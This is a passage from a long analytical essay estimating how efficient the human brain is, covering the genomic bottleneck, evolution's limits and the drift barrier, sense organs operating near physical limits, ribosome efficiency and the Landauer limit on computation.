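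Compression also did not make the networks learn a given task faster. On the photographs, they started at a higher level and then improved along the same curve as the others. These results don't settle whether evolution found better ways to learn from little data.

The similarity between visual and auditory cortex could mean that selection found one excellent circuit, or that the genome had no room for two specialised ones. A fly's genome is large enough to specify much more of its brain's wiring than ours can. The FlyWire team sorted the fly's neurons into more than 8,400 types, with an average of about 16 neurons each. The 3,300 types in the human survey would average over 20 million neurons each. The two projects defined types differently, and a short-lived fly probably depends more on innate behaviour, but the gap is large enough to suggest that big brains reuse the same components partly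 because their genomes can't specify more variety.

Even if the bottleneck is a good regulariser, engineers can restrict an artificial network in a similar way while it trains. Networks that apply the same edge detector across a whole image already do this. Engineers can also choose how tight to make the restriction and lift it after training, whereas a brain has to take the bottleneck its genome imposes.

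Neither interpretation helps much in estimating how many operations a brain needs. The digit-reading network performs about 635,000 multiplications per image whether its weights come from ordinary training or from 1,973 numbers. Repeating a circuit across the cortex likewise saves space in the genome but doesn't reduce the number of operations.

### A recipe and not a blueprint

Some biologists object to treating the genome as a compressed wiring diagram at all. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, point out that parts of the genome don't correspond to parts of the body the way parts of a blueprint correspond to parts of the finished object. They find a recipe a better comparison, because a cake recipe sets up the conditions for physical and chemical processes to produce the cake without having to describe those processes. The Transmitter's *The genome offers a recipe, not a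 blueprint, for the brain* (2026) likewise attributes much of brain development to self-organisation.

If they are right, the genome's size in bits limits how much information an animal can inherit through its DNA, but not how complex its brain can become. Chance adds differences, which is why genetically identical animals raised in the same conditions still vary. Experience adds far more. Byrnes's estimate that a person stores at most about 1e12 bits is more than 150 times the capacity of the genome, and Cannell's estimate of 1e15 is a thousand times higher than Byrnes's. If adults store anywhere near either amount, most of what their synapses store did not come from their DNA.

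The genome's size makes it plausible that the untrained human brain has a compact description. *Concept of E-machine* argues that this description could fit on a floppy disk, which holds about 1.4 megabytes, and that a fairly small program could simulate the untrained brain on powerful enough hardware. But the genome works only inside a living cell, which supplies the necessary chemistry. A program that followed the same recipe would have to simulate that chemistry or replace it with rules that set the connections directly. Those rules might be short but still very hard to find. According to Zador, evolution needed hundreds of millions of years and countless quadrillions of animals to find the ones in our genome.

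## Why can evolution not redesign the brain, and how much waste could selection leave in place?

The evolutionary search that produced the human genome was enormous, but in every generation it could build only on animals that survived and bred. A change that is useful only after ten more changes therefore usually disappears before the next one occurs. An engineer, by contrast, can leave a machine in pieces for a year while rebuilding it differently.

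In *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), the geneticist François Jacob compared natural selection to a tinkerer. An engineer starts with a plan and gets materials and tools to suit it, while a tinkerer makes something workable out of whatever is at hand. Lungs, for example, began as an enlarged patch of gullet in fish that swallowed air in stagnant water, and parts of the ear began as pieces of jaw. Genes change in a similar way. When a gene is duplicated by accident, the spare copy can take on a new function while the original keeps the old one.

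As an example of tinkering, Jacob described the human cortex as a new structure on top of an old emotional brain, like a jet engine on a horse cart. He took this picture from Paul MacLean's work of 1949. Neuroscientists have since largely dropped it, because fish and reptiles already have a version of the region from which the mammalian cortex develops. The cortex is therefore a modified old part, which fits the idea of tinkering better than an entirely new structure would.

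### Old parts and odd layouts

Moravec thought evolution was good at adjusting a design but bad at replacing its foundations, because too many things would have to change correctly at once. His example of an old foundation was the chemical signalling that neurons share with bacteria. Some of the machinery for spikes is also older than neurons. In 2011 Benjamin Liebeskind and colleagues found that a single-celled relative of animals has a gene for the kind of sodium channel that neurons use to produce spikes.

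Animals do have electrical synapses, which pass signals between cells faster than chemical synapses. Carlsmith describes how their channels let charged atoms flow straight from one cell into the next within a fraction of a millisecond. Electrical synapses seem to be much rarer and can do less, since a chemical synapse can amplify a signal. Brains therefore probably rely on chemical synapses partly because they are more useful. The spike is a better example of an old part that evolution could not replace, because no animal has ever had a metal wire.

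The best-known odd layout is the vertebrate eye, whose light-detecting cells point away from the light, behind a layer of neurons and blood vessels. The optic nerve passes through the retina, which leaves a blind spot. Octopus eyes work almost the same way, but their detectors face the light. Jacob used the two eyes to show that selection works with the materials already available.

The vertebrate layout has benefits, though, because it puts the detectors close to a rich blood supply and next to a layer of cells that recycles their light-sensitive pigment. In 2014 Amichai Labin and colleagues found that long support cells in the guinea pig retina guide red and green light to the cones, which handle daylight and colour, while more of the blue light reaches the rods, which work in dim light. These findings make the layout look much less wasteful, but they don't show that it is the best possible.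 Some of the benefits may have evolved after the layout could no longer be reversed.

A clearer case is the nerve that controls the voice box. On the left side it runs from the brain down into the chest, loops under the main artery and climbs back up the neck. In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a direct route past the gills. As necks grew longer, adding a little length each time was a smaller change than rerouting the nerve, and in a giraffe the detour is now several metres long. The extra length is plainly wasteful, but it involves only one thin nerve on each side, so the energy lost is tiny.

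Brain circuits may have less of this kind of waste. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth told Scientific American that the circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events have the same basic arrangement in honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals. If those lineages evolved this arrangement separately, it is probably a very good way to arrange neurons. But they all inherited neurons from a common ancestor, so the similarity isn't evidence of how good a circuit made of other parts could be.

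### Building and repairing a brain that is in use

A brain has to work while it is still being built, whereas a chip is switched on only once it is finished. An embryo's cells must stay alive while they divide, move into place and grow axons, and at birth the half-built brain must already control breathing and sucking.

Each stage of growth sets up the signals for the next, so a mutation that alters an early stage disturbs everything that follows. The developmental neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert compares evolving a new brain to building a battleship out of modified aeroplane parts. Large changes to development are usually fatal. Jacob cites estimates that half of all human conceptions end in miscarriage, often because the embryo has the wrong number of chromosomes.

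A fully grown brain also has to repair itself while it keeps working. Most neurons last a lifetime, but many of their proteins wear out within days or weeks, so each cell carries its own copy of the genome and the equipment to make replacements. This upkeep takes between a quarter and a half of the brain's energy. A machine that somebody else maintains could avoid this upkeep, which would save at most half the energy and leave the number of operations unchanged.

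### Do brain regions have to grow together?

If a brain could enlarge one region only by enlarging them all, it might carry a lot of unneeded tissue. In 1995 Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington compared brain regions in 131 species of primates, bats and insect-eating mammals. Overall brain size accounted for about 96% of the variation in the size of these regions. The main exception was the system for smell.

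They traced this to the order in which regions form, which is much the same across mammals. When development is stretched over a longer time, regions whose precursor cells divide for longer grow more. Suppose the precursors double at each division, and those in one region stop after 10 divisions and those in another after 20. Making development a tenth longer gives the first region one more division and the second two more, so the first doubles in size and the second quadruples. On this account, the human cortex is so large partly because it finishes forming late.

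A figure of 96% still leaves regions considerable freedom to vary, because brain sizes differ so much. If the size of a region typically differs from the average by a factor of ten across species, the remaining 4% of the variation (measured on a logarithmic scale) corresponds to a typical difference of about 1.6 times in either direction. In 2000 Robert Barton and Paul Harvey found that regions with close working connections had evolved together, separately from other regions. Reinmar Hager and colleagues tested the idea genetically in 2012 with more than 10,000 mice. They found separate genetic influences on the sizes of seven brain parts, and those sizes were weakly correlated or uncorrelated.

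The most direct test of whether brain regions can change size separately is a breeding experiment. In 2021 Stephanie Fong and colleagues reported breeding guppies for a larger or smaller telencephalon, the front part of the brain, relative to the rest. After four generations the telencephalon had changed substantially in size and the other regions had not. Shared growth is therefore probably an easy way for evolution to change brain size more than a strict limit, and a region that wasted a lot of energy could have shrunk without the others shrinking too.

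### How small a saving can selection favour?

A mutation that saves energy and does no harm can still disappear by chance. Each generation inherits a random sample of the previous one's genes, and in a small population luck can outweigh a slight advantage. Let s be that advantage, so that carriers leave on average 1 + s offspring for each one that non-carriers leave. Let N be the effective population size, the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose genetic diversity at the same rate as the real one.

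The geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out how these quantities affect a new mutation's chance of spreading to the whole population. Compared with a mutation that has no effect, the chance changes by a factor of

x / (1 − e^(−x)), where x = 4Ns.

When s is well below 1/(2N), this factor is close to 1 and selection hardly matters. Biologists call 1/(2N) the drift barrier. *Modeling the growth of organisms validates a general relation between metabolic costs and natural selection* (Ilker and Hinczewski, 2018) puts the barrier at 1/N instead, but selection weakens gradually around it, so a factor of two makes little difference. The paper gives N as roughly 10,000 in vertebrates, a million in invertebrates and up to ten billion in bacteria. For N = 10,000, the barrier is 1/20,000, or 5e-5.

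Turning this into energy requires an assumption about how much an animal gains by saving energy. A common assumption is that s equals the fraction of the animal's resting energy that the mutation saves. The reasoning is that energy not needed for upkeep can go into growth, so the animal reproduces sooner. Ilker and Hinczewski tested a version of this in a mathematical model of growth, multiplying the fraction by the natural logarithm of the average number of offspring (0.69 for a cell that splits in two). This version was accurate to within 15% for single-celled organisms and always within a factor of ten for multicellular ones. A real animal might gain less than this when food is plentiful and more when it is starving.

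On this assumption, if the brain uses 20% of resting energy, the smallest saving that selection can reliably favour is

5e-5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5e-4,

or about 0.03% of the brain's energy. That is 5 milliwatts, or a tenth of a kilocalorie a day. It is also roughly what 10 million of the cortex's 19 billion neurons use. The table gives the chance that a mutation takes over the population, compared with one that has no effect.

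| Change in the brain's energy use | s | If it saves energy | If it wastes energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025% | 5e-6 | 1.1 times | 0.9 times |
| 0.025% | 5e-5 | 2.3 times | 0.3 times |
| 0.25% | 5e-4 | 20 times | 4e-8 times |

A mutation that wastes 0.25% of the brain's energy and brings no benefit therefore has almost no chance of spreading to the whole population. One that saves as much has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance each time it appears, but similar mutations recur over millions of years. If the assumption about energy overstates the benefit tenfold, the barrier rises to about 0.25% of the brain's energy, which is still small.

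The same calculation applies to operations. Spikes in the cortex and the currents they cause use a little over 1 of the brain's 20 watts, so 5 milliwatts is about 0.5% of that power. One mutation can affect billions of synaptic events, and selection would favour a mutation that removed 1% of the cortex's spikes without harming the animal.

### How waste could survive

The barrier applies to each mutation separately, so small losses can add up. A thousand genes that each wasted 0.01% of the brain's energy would together waste 10%. But for the brain to use ten times the energy it needs, about 9,000 of the roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes would each have to waste that much. That seems unlikely, although small losses could also build up in the genome's many regulatory switches.

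Selection also needs time. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, calculate that a mutation with a 0.1% advantage takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 1 in 10,000 people to half the population. On the assumption above, saving 0.5% of the brain's energy would give this advantage. Recent human features may therefore contain waste that selection has not had time to remove. The basic parts of neurons, by contrast, are hundreds of millions of years old, and selection refined them long before humans existed, in small animals with much larger populations.

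Selection should therefore have removed most of the waste that one harmless mutation could eliminate, at least from the older parts of the brain. Much larger waste can persist where every small change makes things worse, a situation biologists call a local optimum. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest the human appendix as an example. People might have been better off without one before surgery existed, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected. If so, selection would work against each step towards losing it.

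An improvement that needs two mutations, each useless without the other, is very unlikely to arise by luck in a single birth. A given DNA letter changes about once in 1e8 births, so two particular changes arise together about once in 1e16. With 10,000 births per generation, that would take about a trillion generations. The improvement can evolve more easily if the first mutation does very little harm. A mutation whose harm is below the drift barrier can spread by chance, and the second can then arise in its carriers. Drift is stronger in small populations, so they are worse at removing small wastes but better at reaching improvements that begin with a slightly harmful change.

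Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter, warning against overly simple models of the brain, said that evolution works by adding complexity, not by simplifying. But a system that grows by additions may also keep steps that a fresh design would leave out, so the brain's complexity could be useful computation or a leftover from earlier stages of evolution.

The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, yet a few people are born without one, and some of them reportedly have no symptoms. These cases suggest that a person can do many tasks without a cerebellum, but they are weak evidence that it wastes energy. A doctor could easily miss a handicap that reduced the number of surviving offspring by 1%, even though that is 200 times the drift barrier and therefore large enough for selection to act against.

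### Why hasn't evolution done it already?

Bostrom and Sandberg propose a test for anyone who hopes to improve on an evolved trait. If the change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved it? Without a good answer, they think we should suspect a hidden cost. They accept three kinds of answer:

- **Changed trade-offs.** Conditions now differ from those in which the trait evolved.
- **Different goals.** We want something other than the most surviving descendants.
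- **Evolutionary inability.** Evolution could not make the change, was stuck in a local optimum or had too little time.

The test was designed for drugs and genetic changes in people, and brain size is one of its main examples. A larger brain needs more food, which was often scarce. The demand is hardest to meet early in life, when a newborn's brain uses about 60% of the body's energy. A baby's head also has to fit through a birth canal that walking upright keeps narrow. Plentiful food and Caesarean sections have eased both limits, so a somewhat larger brain could be worth having now even if it was a handicap before.

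An experiment with guppies supports the idea that brain size involves a trade-off. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported that two generations of selective breeding had produced lines whose brains differed in size by about 9%. Females with larger brains did better at a task that required telling numbers apart, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring. Guppies had enough genetic variation for selection to enlarge their brains, so these disadvantages are a good explanation for why natural selection hadn't already done so.

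Our goals also differ from evolution's, and modern life places different demands on the brain than our ancestors' lives did. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, point out that there has been little selection specifically for reading or formal mathematics. They suggest that a brain might do better at abstract work if it gave up some of the cortex that handles smell or visual motion. Hunter-gatherers needed to notice movement at the edge of their vision, but such movement distracts someone reading a spreadsheet.

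The wide variation in human ability is harder to reconcile with a finely tuned brain. If selection had pushed reasoning and memory to their limits, we might expect healthy people to be much more alike. Bostrom and colleagues give a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability, so brain size accounts for only about 16% of the variation. Most of the variation must therefore be among people whose brains are similar in size and presumably use similar amounts of energy.

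The drift barrier helps explain this. Genetic studies have linked test scores to variants at hundreds of places in the genome, each with a tiny effect. Selection can do little about the weakest of these variants, and new mutations keep adding more. Extra ability may also have brought few extra descendants beyond some point, or come with disadvantages elsewhere. Whatever the reasons, the average brain falls short of the best that human biology allows, at least on these tests. We can't convert that shortfall into a number of wasted operations, because test scores rank people without measuring how much work their brains do.

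For machines, evolutionary inability is the most useful answer. Bostrom and Sandberg note that DNA codes for proteins that work in water with fairly weak chemical forces, so animals could hardly have evolved silicon chips. That is enough to explain why brains don't have fast, reliable switches. But Bostrom and Sandberg add that if evolution could have reached the same result by some other means, we still have to explain why it didn't. This condition matters a great deal for compute.

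A method that needs fewer operations can fail this condition, because neurons might be able to use it too. If a way to recognise faces with fewer operations worked with slow, noisy parts and could evolve through small genetic changes, brains would probably use it already. Engineers are more likely to succeed with methods that depend on something neurons can't do, such as running thousands of fast steps in sequence or doing exact arithmetic.

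## Do eyes, ears and neurons work near physical limits?

If natural selection eliminates most of the waste that small changes can remove, the oldest and simplest parts of nervous systems should work about as well as physics allows. Sense organs are a good place to check, because physicists can often calculate how well any detector could do a precise task under stated conditions, such as reporting whether a flash of light occurred. Researchers can then measure how close an animal or a cell comes to that limit. A limit that takes a cell's size or materials as given is easier to reach than one that doesn't.

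### Seeing a few photons

Light comes in indivisible units called photons, and a dim lamp emits them at random. If a flash delivers m photons on average, it delivers exactly k with probability

e^(−m) m^k / k!.

In 1942 Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne found that people who had spent a long time in the dark needed 54 to 148 photons at the surface of the eye to see a flash. Reichardt's *Quantum Sensitivity of Light Receptors in the Compound Eye* says that the retina's rods absorbed at most 5 to 14 of these. The flash covered about 500 rods, so the chance that any two photons landed in the same rod was about 2% for 5 photons and 17% for 14. A single photon must therefore be enough to trigger a rod.

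The subjects saw a given flash on some trials and missed it on others, mostly because the number of photons they absorbed varied from trial to trial. If someone needs to absorb at least 6 photons to see a flash, and absorbs 6 on average, they will absorb enough only 55% of the time. According to *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes*, a less widely appreciated result of the 1942 study is that people's answers depended almost entirely on whether their rods had absorbed enough photons.

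In 1979 Denis Baylor, Trevor Lamb and King-Wai Yau recorded the current from single toad rods and found a distinct pulse for each absorbed photon. Later recordings showed that monkey rods produce similar pulses in complete darkness, about once every 160 seconds, when heat triggers a pigment molecule. A rod contains roughly 100 million of these molecules, so heat triggers each one about once every 500 years.

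Whether a person can notice a single photon is less certain. In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016) used a crystal that splits one photon into two. When a camera detected one of the pair, the other was probably on its way to the subject's eye. Three men had to say which of two moments contained the photon. They were right on 51.6% of 2,420 trials, and on 60% of the 242 trials where they felt most confident.

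Even a perfect observer would not have scored much higher. The second photon reached the eye only about 20% of the time, and the team estimated that the eye turns about 30% of arriving photons into a signal. Only 6% of trials therefore produced a signal, and guessing on the rest gives a score of 53%. But the team's result was only 1.6 standard errors above chance. Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues (2024) report in *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding* that they ran nearly identical experiments with more trials, not yet published at the time, and that people did no better than chance. *Introduction to Quantum Ophthalmology* (2026) still treats the 2016 result as established, but *One photon in a sea of darkness* (Vanderleek, 2025) describes physicists at Leiden testing the question again in 2025.

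Kilpeläinen and colleagues also ran a more informative test. They recorded from ganglion cells, which carry the eye's output to the brain, in monkey retinas, and gave five people the same two tasks. One was to tell a dim flash from darkness. A perfect detector is right whenever it absorbs at least one photon and guesses otherwise, so its score is

1 − e^(−m)/2,

which reaches 75% at an average of 0.69 absorbed photons. The ganglion cells that best matched human vision needed 6.7, about ten times as many. The other task was to tell which of two dim flashes was brighter. Here both the cells and the people came close to the limit. The team's explanation is that a synapse late in this pathway passes on a signal only when two or more photons arrive together within a pool of about 2,000 rods. This discards lone photons, but it also discards most of the noise.

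Accidental pulses from the rods account for part of the tenfold gap. About 6,900 rods feed each of these ganglion cells, and each rod produces one accidental pulse every 160 seconds on average. Together they produce roughly 9 in the fifth of a second over which rods add up light. With this noise, even perfect processing would need about 3 photons to score 75%. The retina is therefore within a factor of about two of the best its pigment allows, and a factor of ten short of a noiseless detector.

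The eye also fails to detect most of the photons that enter it. According to Kilpeläinen and colleagues, 45% of blue-green light reaches the retina, and the rods respond to about 31% of that, or 14% of the light that enters the eye. If the 14% figure is right, rather than the 30% that Tinsley and colleagues assumed, a perfect observer in Tinsley's experiment would have scored only 51.4%. Cats, unlike humans, recover some of the lost light with a reflective layer behind the retina, which gives photons a second chance of hitting a rod.

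### Hearing through thermal jitter

The ear detects sound with hair cells, each of which has a bundle of tiny stiff rods on top. Sound bends the bundle, and the bending opens channels in the cell. The bundle also shakes constantly because water molecules collide with it. If κ is its stiffness, k Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature, the typical size of this shaking is

x = √(kT/κ).

Thermal motion displaces a hair bundle in the inner ear by about 2 nanometres if the bundle's stiffness is about 0.001 newtons per metre. The faintest sounds a person can hear move the bundle by only about 0.3 nanometres.

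A cell can detect such a small signal by averaging over time. Reducing the jitter from 2 nanometres to 0.3 takes (2/0.3)², or about 44, independent measurements. If the jitter changed completely every millisecond, that would take about 44 milliseconds. Hair cells also respond mainly to a narrow range of frequencies, which excludes most of the jitter, and they use energy to amplify movements at those frequencies.

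In 1989 Winfried Denk and Watt Webb measured the thermal shaking of hair bundles from a frog's inner ear and found matching fluctuations in the cells' voltage. The cells' own electrical noise was low enough for these fluctuations to be detectable, so reducing it further would have helped the cells little. As with the rods, this limit applies to a particular kind of detector, and a bundle with a different stiffness or less friction would have a different limit.

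### The facets of an insect's eye

An insect's compound eye consists of many small lenses, or facets, that point in slightly different directions. Small facets let the eye sample more directions, but light spreads out when it passes through a small opening, an effect called diffraction, and this blurs the image. For light of wavelength λ and a facet of width d, the blur covers an angle of about λ/d. On an eye of radius R, neighbouring facets point d/R apart. Vision is sharpest roughly where these two angles are equal, which gives

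d = √(λR).

For green light and an eye with a radius of 1 millimetre, the formula gives a facet width d of 22 micrometres, about the size of facets in bees. In 1952 Horace Barlow compared 27 species of bees, wasps and their relatives and found that facet width grew with the square root of eye size, as the formula predicts.

The same formula shows how limited compound eyes are. A person with good sight can resolve about a sixtieth of a degree. A compound eye would need a radius of nearly 6 metres to do this, whereas the human eye, with its single lens, has a radius of about 12 millimetres. Selection has brought the facets close to the best size for a compound eye (B/C is close to 1), but a compound eye is a very poor way to get sharp vision (C/T is huge).

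### How well bacteria sense chemicals

Berg and Purcell applied the same kind of reasoning to single cells in *Physics of Chemoreception* (1977). A bacterium that swims towards food has to judge its concentration from molecules that drift into the cell at random. Let a be the cell's radius, c the concentration and D the speed of diffusion. About ca³ molecules are near the cell at any moment, and diffusion replaces them every a²/D seconds. In a time T the cell can therefore count about DacT molecules. Random counts vary by roughly their square root, so the relative error is

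1/√(DacT).

*Functional and evolutionary aspects of chemoreceptors* calculates how long it would take to measure the concentration of a typical small molecule to within 1% when it is present at 1 micromolar (about 600 molecules per cubic micrometre). A cell with a radius of 1 micrometre could do this in 17 milliseconds, while a single receptor with a radius of 1 nanometre would need 17 seconds.

A cell doesn't need to cover itself with receptors to do this well. A molecule that reaches the cell usually bumps into it many times before drifting away. With N receptors of radius s, the chance that it finds one is

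Ns/(Ns + πa).

About 3,100 receptors 1 nanometre in radius would catch half the molecules while covering less than a thousandth of the surface.

Berg and Purcell concluded that bacteria sense chemicals almost as well as physics allows, and many biophysicists built on that conclusion. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues tested it by measurement. *E. coli* swims in straight runs, tumbles at random to change direction, and tumbles less often when conditions are improving, so it needs to detect how fast the chemical's concentration is changing. The team tracked swimming cells, measured the activity of the enzyme that relays the receptors' signal, and calculated how much information this activity carried about the change. In shallow gradients, it carried at most about 1.4% of the information available from the arriving molecules. In steeper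 ones, it carried up to about 10%, mainly because even a poor sensor does fairly well when the signal is strong.

Berg and Purcell had shown only that a bacterium could in principle make a good enough measurement. Other researchers had placed a marine bacterium within a factor of 6 of the limit. Mattingly and colleagues argue that those researchers set the limit about 90 times too low by assuming that the cell averages over only a tenth of a second.

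A hundredfold loss of information slows the cell's climb up the gradient by much less than a hundredfold. Endres (2026) notes in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* that an ideal cell in the team's simulations climbed only a few times faster than a real one. Mattingly and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. The cell has to sense many chemicals over a wide range of concentrations and stay near a source once it gets there, and more accurate sensing might use too much energy. Weak selection is an unlikely explanation, since bacterial populations are so large that even tiny advantages can spread.

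### From photoreceptors to neurons

The best-known test of whether neurons waste the signal from a good sensor used H1, a large neuron in the fly's brain that responds when the scene moves sideways. Photons arrive at random and the eye's facets blur the image, so the photoreceptors' signals are never enough to determine exactly how far the scene has moved. William Bialek, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and colleagues measured the noise in blowfly photoreceptors and calculated the smallest movement that any circuit could detect from their signals. They then compared this limit with how precisely they could estimate the movement from H1's spikes.

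In studies published in 1991 and 1995, the fly neuron H1 came within about a factor of two of the limit over a few hundredths of a second. It could signal shifts of around a tenth of a degree, although neighbouring photoreceptors point more than a degree apart. A small shift slightly changes the light at each photoreceptor, and pooling signals from thousands of photoreceptors makes the change detectable. This is stronger evidence than the sensitivity of a rod, because the fly has to compare neighbouring signals over time and combine them well.

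However, extra precision takes a lot of energy. Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007), in *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, compared the same type of photoreceptor in four species. They showed each cell the same kind of flickering light, measured how many bits a second its voltage carried, and calculated its energy use from the ions that crossed its membrane. They calculated that a blowfly photoreceptor uses 7 billion ATP molecules a second in bright light, close to the 6.5 billion other researchers had estimated from oxygen use.

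In dim light, the photoreceptors of all four fly species sent information at almost the same rate, which suggests that the randomness of photon arrivals limited them all. In bright light, those of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* reached about 200 bits a second. Those of the larger, faster blowfly and flesh fly reached about 1,000, but used 25 times the energy. Across the four species, energy use rose roughly as the 1.7 power of the maximum information rate, so doubling the rate takes about 3.2 times the energy.

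Juusola and Song (2017), in *How a fly photoreceptor samples light information in time*, trace the limit in bright light to the cell's structure. Its light-sensitive membrane forms many tiny tubes, and each tube needs time to recover after it responds to a photon. More tubes mean more membrane, so more ions flow through it. A high-capacity cell also uses more energy when there is no signal to transmit. In complete darkness, photoreceptors still used about a fifth as much energy as in full daylight. In the blowfly, this energy use in darkness was about 2% of the resting animal's total.

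Neurons that fire more often may also convey less information per spike. In *The Natural Variation of a Neural Code*, the H1 neurons of blowflies carried 20% more information than those of flesh flies but fired about 45% more often, so each spike carried about 17% less information.

These diminishing returns favour many slow units over a few fast ones. Five fruit fly photoreceptors could together send as many bits as one blowfly photoreceptor for a fifth of the energy, if each carried different information. As with sparse firing, using more cells can save energy, so a large number of cells is not in itself a sign of waste.

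### Building proteins with little energy

Ribosomes come closer to a limit on energy than any other part of the cell, though they don't carry signals between neurons. They build proteins by adding amino acids one at a time in the order that a gene specifies. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017) treats this as writing a text in an alphabet of 20 letters. Choosing one of 20 equally likely letters takes log₂20, or 4.3, bits. Multiplying this by the Landauer limit for one bit gives a minimum of 1.2e-20 joules per amino acid. A ribosome uses four ATP molecules, or 3.2e-19 joules, for each amino acid, which is 26 times the minimum.

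The factor of 26 depends on what the minimum includes. The ribosome also has to gather amino acids drifting in the cell, and one way of counting part of that work raises the minimum 1.6-fold and lowers the factor to 16. But the smallest bacteria spend so much of their effort replacing damaged proteins that each useful amino acid takes more than ten times as much energy as in large bacteria. Kempes and colleagues warn that the result doesn't prove that selection produced this efficiency, since most chemical processes that do this job might be about as efficient.

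A ribosome uses roughly one ATP molecule per bit. The rat relay neurons that Harris and colleagues studied used more than 4 million, and the figures from Niven and colleagues imply about 7 million for a blowfly photoreceptor in daylight. Neurons have the harder job of sending signals quickly over a distance and through noise, but the comparison shows that one efficient component is little evidence that the rest of the body is efficient. The physicist Jess Riedel likewise said in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020) that some parts of biology may be very efficient, while others may use chemical gradients of billions of molecules to convey about 5 bits.

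### From good parts to a good brain

Even if selection perfected the rod and the ribosome, it may not have perfected the brain's methods, because rods and ribosomes were much easier to improve. Their jobs have hardly changed for hundreds of millions of years (billions, for the ribosome), and a mutation that makes a pigment misfire less often helps an animal see in the dark whatever else it does. Planning a hunt or learning a language has no such simple measure of success, and the best method for either may differ greatly from any that small changes can reach.

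The cases we know about are also biased towards systems whose limits are easy to work out. Researchers can compare a rod cell with its limit because the physics of photons is simple. Nobody knows the fewest operations needed to recognise a face, so nobody can say how far the visual cortex is from that minimum. Even when a limit is known, people can believe that a system works near it on the basis of theory alone, as they did with *E. coli* for more than forty years.

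A system made of good parts can also perform poorly, because small losses build up from stage to stage. Tests that cover many stages are therefore more informative than tests of single parts. When people tell dim flashes apart almost as well as physics allows, every stage from the retina to the decision must be working well. The H1 result covers every step from the fly's photoreceptors to the H1 neuron. Both results are good evidence that neural circuits can combine noisy signals almost optimally, at least for simple tasks that matter to survival.

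Yet nearly all these limits concern how accurate an answer can be, given the photons or molecules that arrive. They don't set a minimum number of operations. For example, a program can average 1,000 readings with 999 additions and one division. Another program could repeat the whole sum a hundred times and give the same answer, so you couldn't distinguish the two by testing their accuracy. Similarly, H1 would be just as close to its limit if the fly used ten times as many synapses to get the same precision.

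## How far is the brain from the thermodynamic limit on computing?

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, a common step in computing. The physicist Rolf Landauer calculated this minimum, now called the Landauer limit, in 1961. Since the brain runs on about 20 watts, the limit caps the number of bits it can erase each second. Some people have used the limit to argue that the brain is almost as efficient as a computer can be, and others to argue that it wastes nearly all its energy.

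### The minimum cost of erasing a bit

A one-bit memory has two possible states, 0 and 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. A system with W equally likely states has an entropy of k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Erasure reduces W from 2 to 1, so the memory's entropy falls by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, and they gain it as heat. At temperature T the heat is at least

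kT ln 2.

By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3e-21 joules. The minimum for n bits is n times as large, as an essay in Inference explains before criticising the principle. Physicists first measured the heat from erasing a single bit in 2012. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) describes how they used a laser to hold a tiny bead in one of two wells and tracked it as it flipped between them.

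The derivation assumes that the memory is in thermal equilibrium. Dago and Bellon (2026), in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, got around the limit with a tiny vibrating device that a feedback system kept out of equilibrium. A brain would have to power any such feedback with energy from food, so the exception probably matters little for the brain.

At the limit of 3e-21 joules per bit, 20 watts could erase about 7e21 bits a second. If 1e14 spikes arrive at synapses each second, the brain uses 2e-13 joules for each one, or 67 million times the limit, though much of that energy goes to upkeep and resting potentials. By Lennie's figures, one synaptic event uses 140,000 ATP molecules, which hold about 1.1e-14 joules. That is still 4 million times the limit.

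One synaptic event may be equivalent to many bit operations, so neither ratio measures waste. For example, adding two 32-bit numbers and keeping only a 32-bit sum erases 32 bits. If a synaptic event did something that required erasing a million bits, its energy use would be within a factor of four of the limit.

Carlsmith used the limit to set an upper bound on the compute needed to match the brain. If a computer needs no more than about one FLOP for each bit the brain erases, then 7e21 FLOP/s is enough. In an interview with Open Philanthropy, the physicist Jared Kaplan called this kind of calculation a very reasonable loose upper bound, but thought the true figure was almost certainly many orders of magnitude lower. Jess Riedel agreed, telling Open Philanthropy that most of what happens in the brain, such as cell maintenance, produces entropy without computing anything. Even the nerves that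 carry a simple command to kick a leg use far more energy than the limit requires for so few bits. David Wolpert, who co-wrote the study of ribosomes, told Carlsmith that he expected neurons to be much less efficient than ribosomes.

### Cannell's case for a brain near the limit

Cannell thinks kT ln 2 is the wrong standard for a working computer. *Brain Efficiency* estimates a more realistic minimum, starting with reliability. A switch keeps its state because an energy barrier E separates that state from the other one, and random thermal motion carries it over the barrier with a probability of roughly

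e^(−E/kT).

If E is kT ln 2, the probability of error is one half, and the switch is useless. This energy, the Landauer limit, is 0.0185 electronvolts (eV) at body temperature. A barrier of 0.1 eV gives an error about 2% of the time, and one of 1 eV about 5 times in 1e17. A chip whose transistors switch 1e19 times a second needs errors to be at least that rare, so Cannell takes about 1 eV, more than 50 times the Landauer limit, as the energy needed for a reliable bit.

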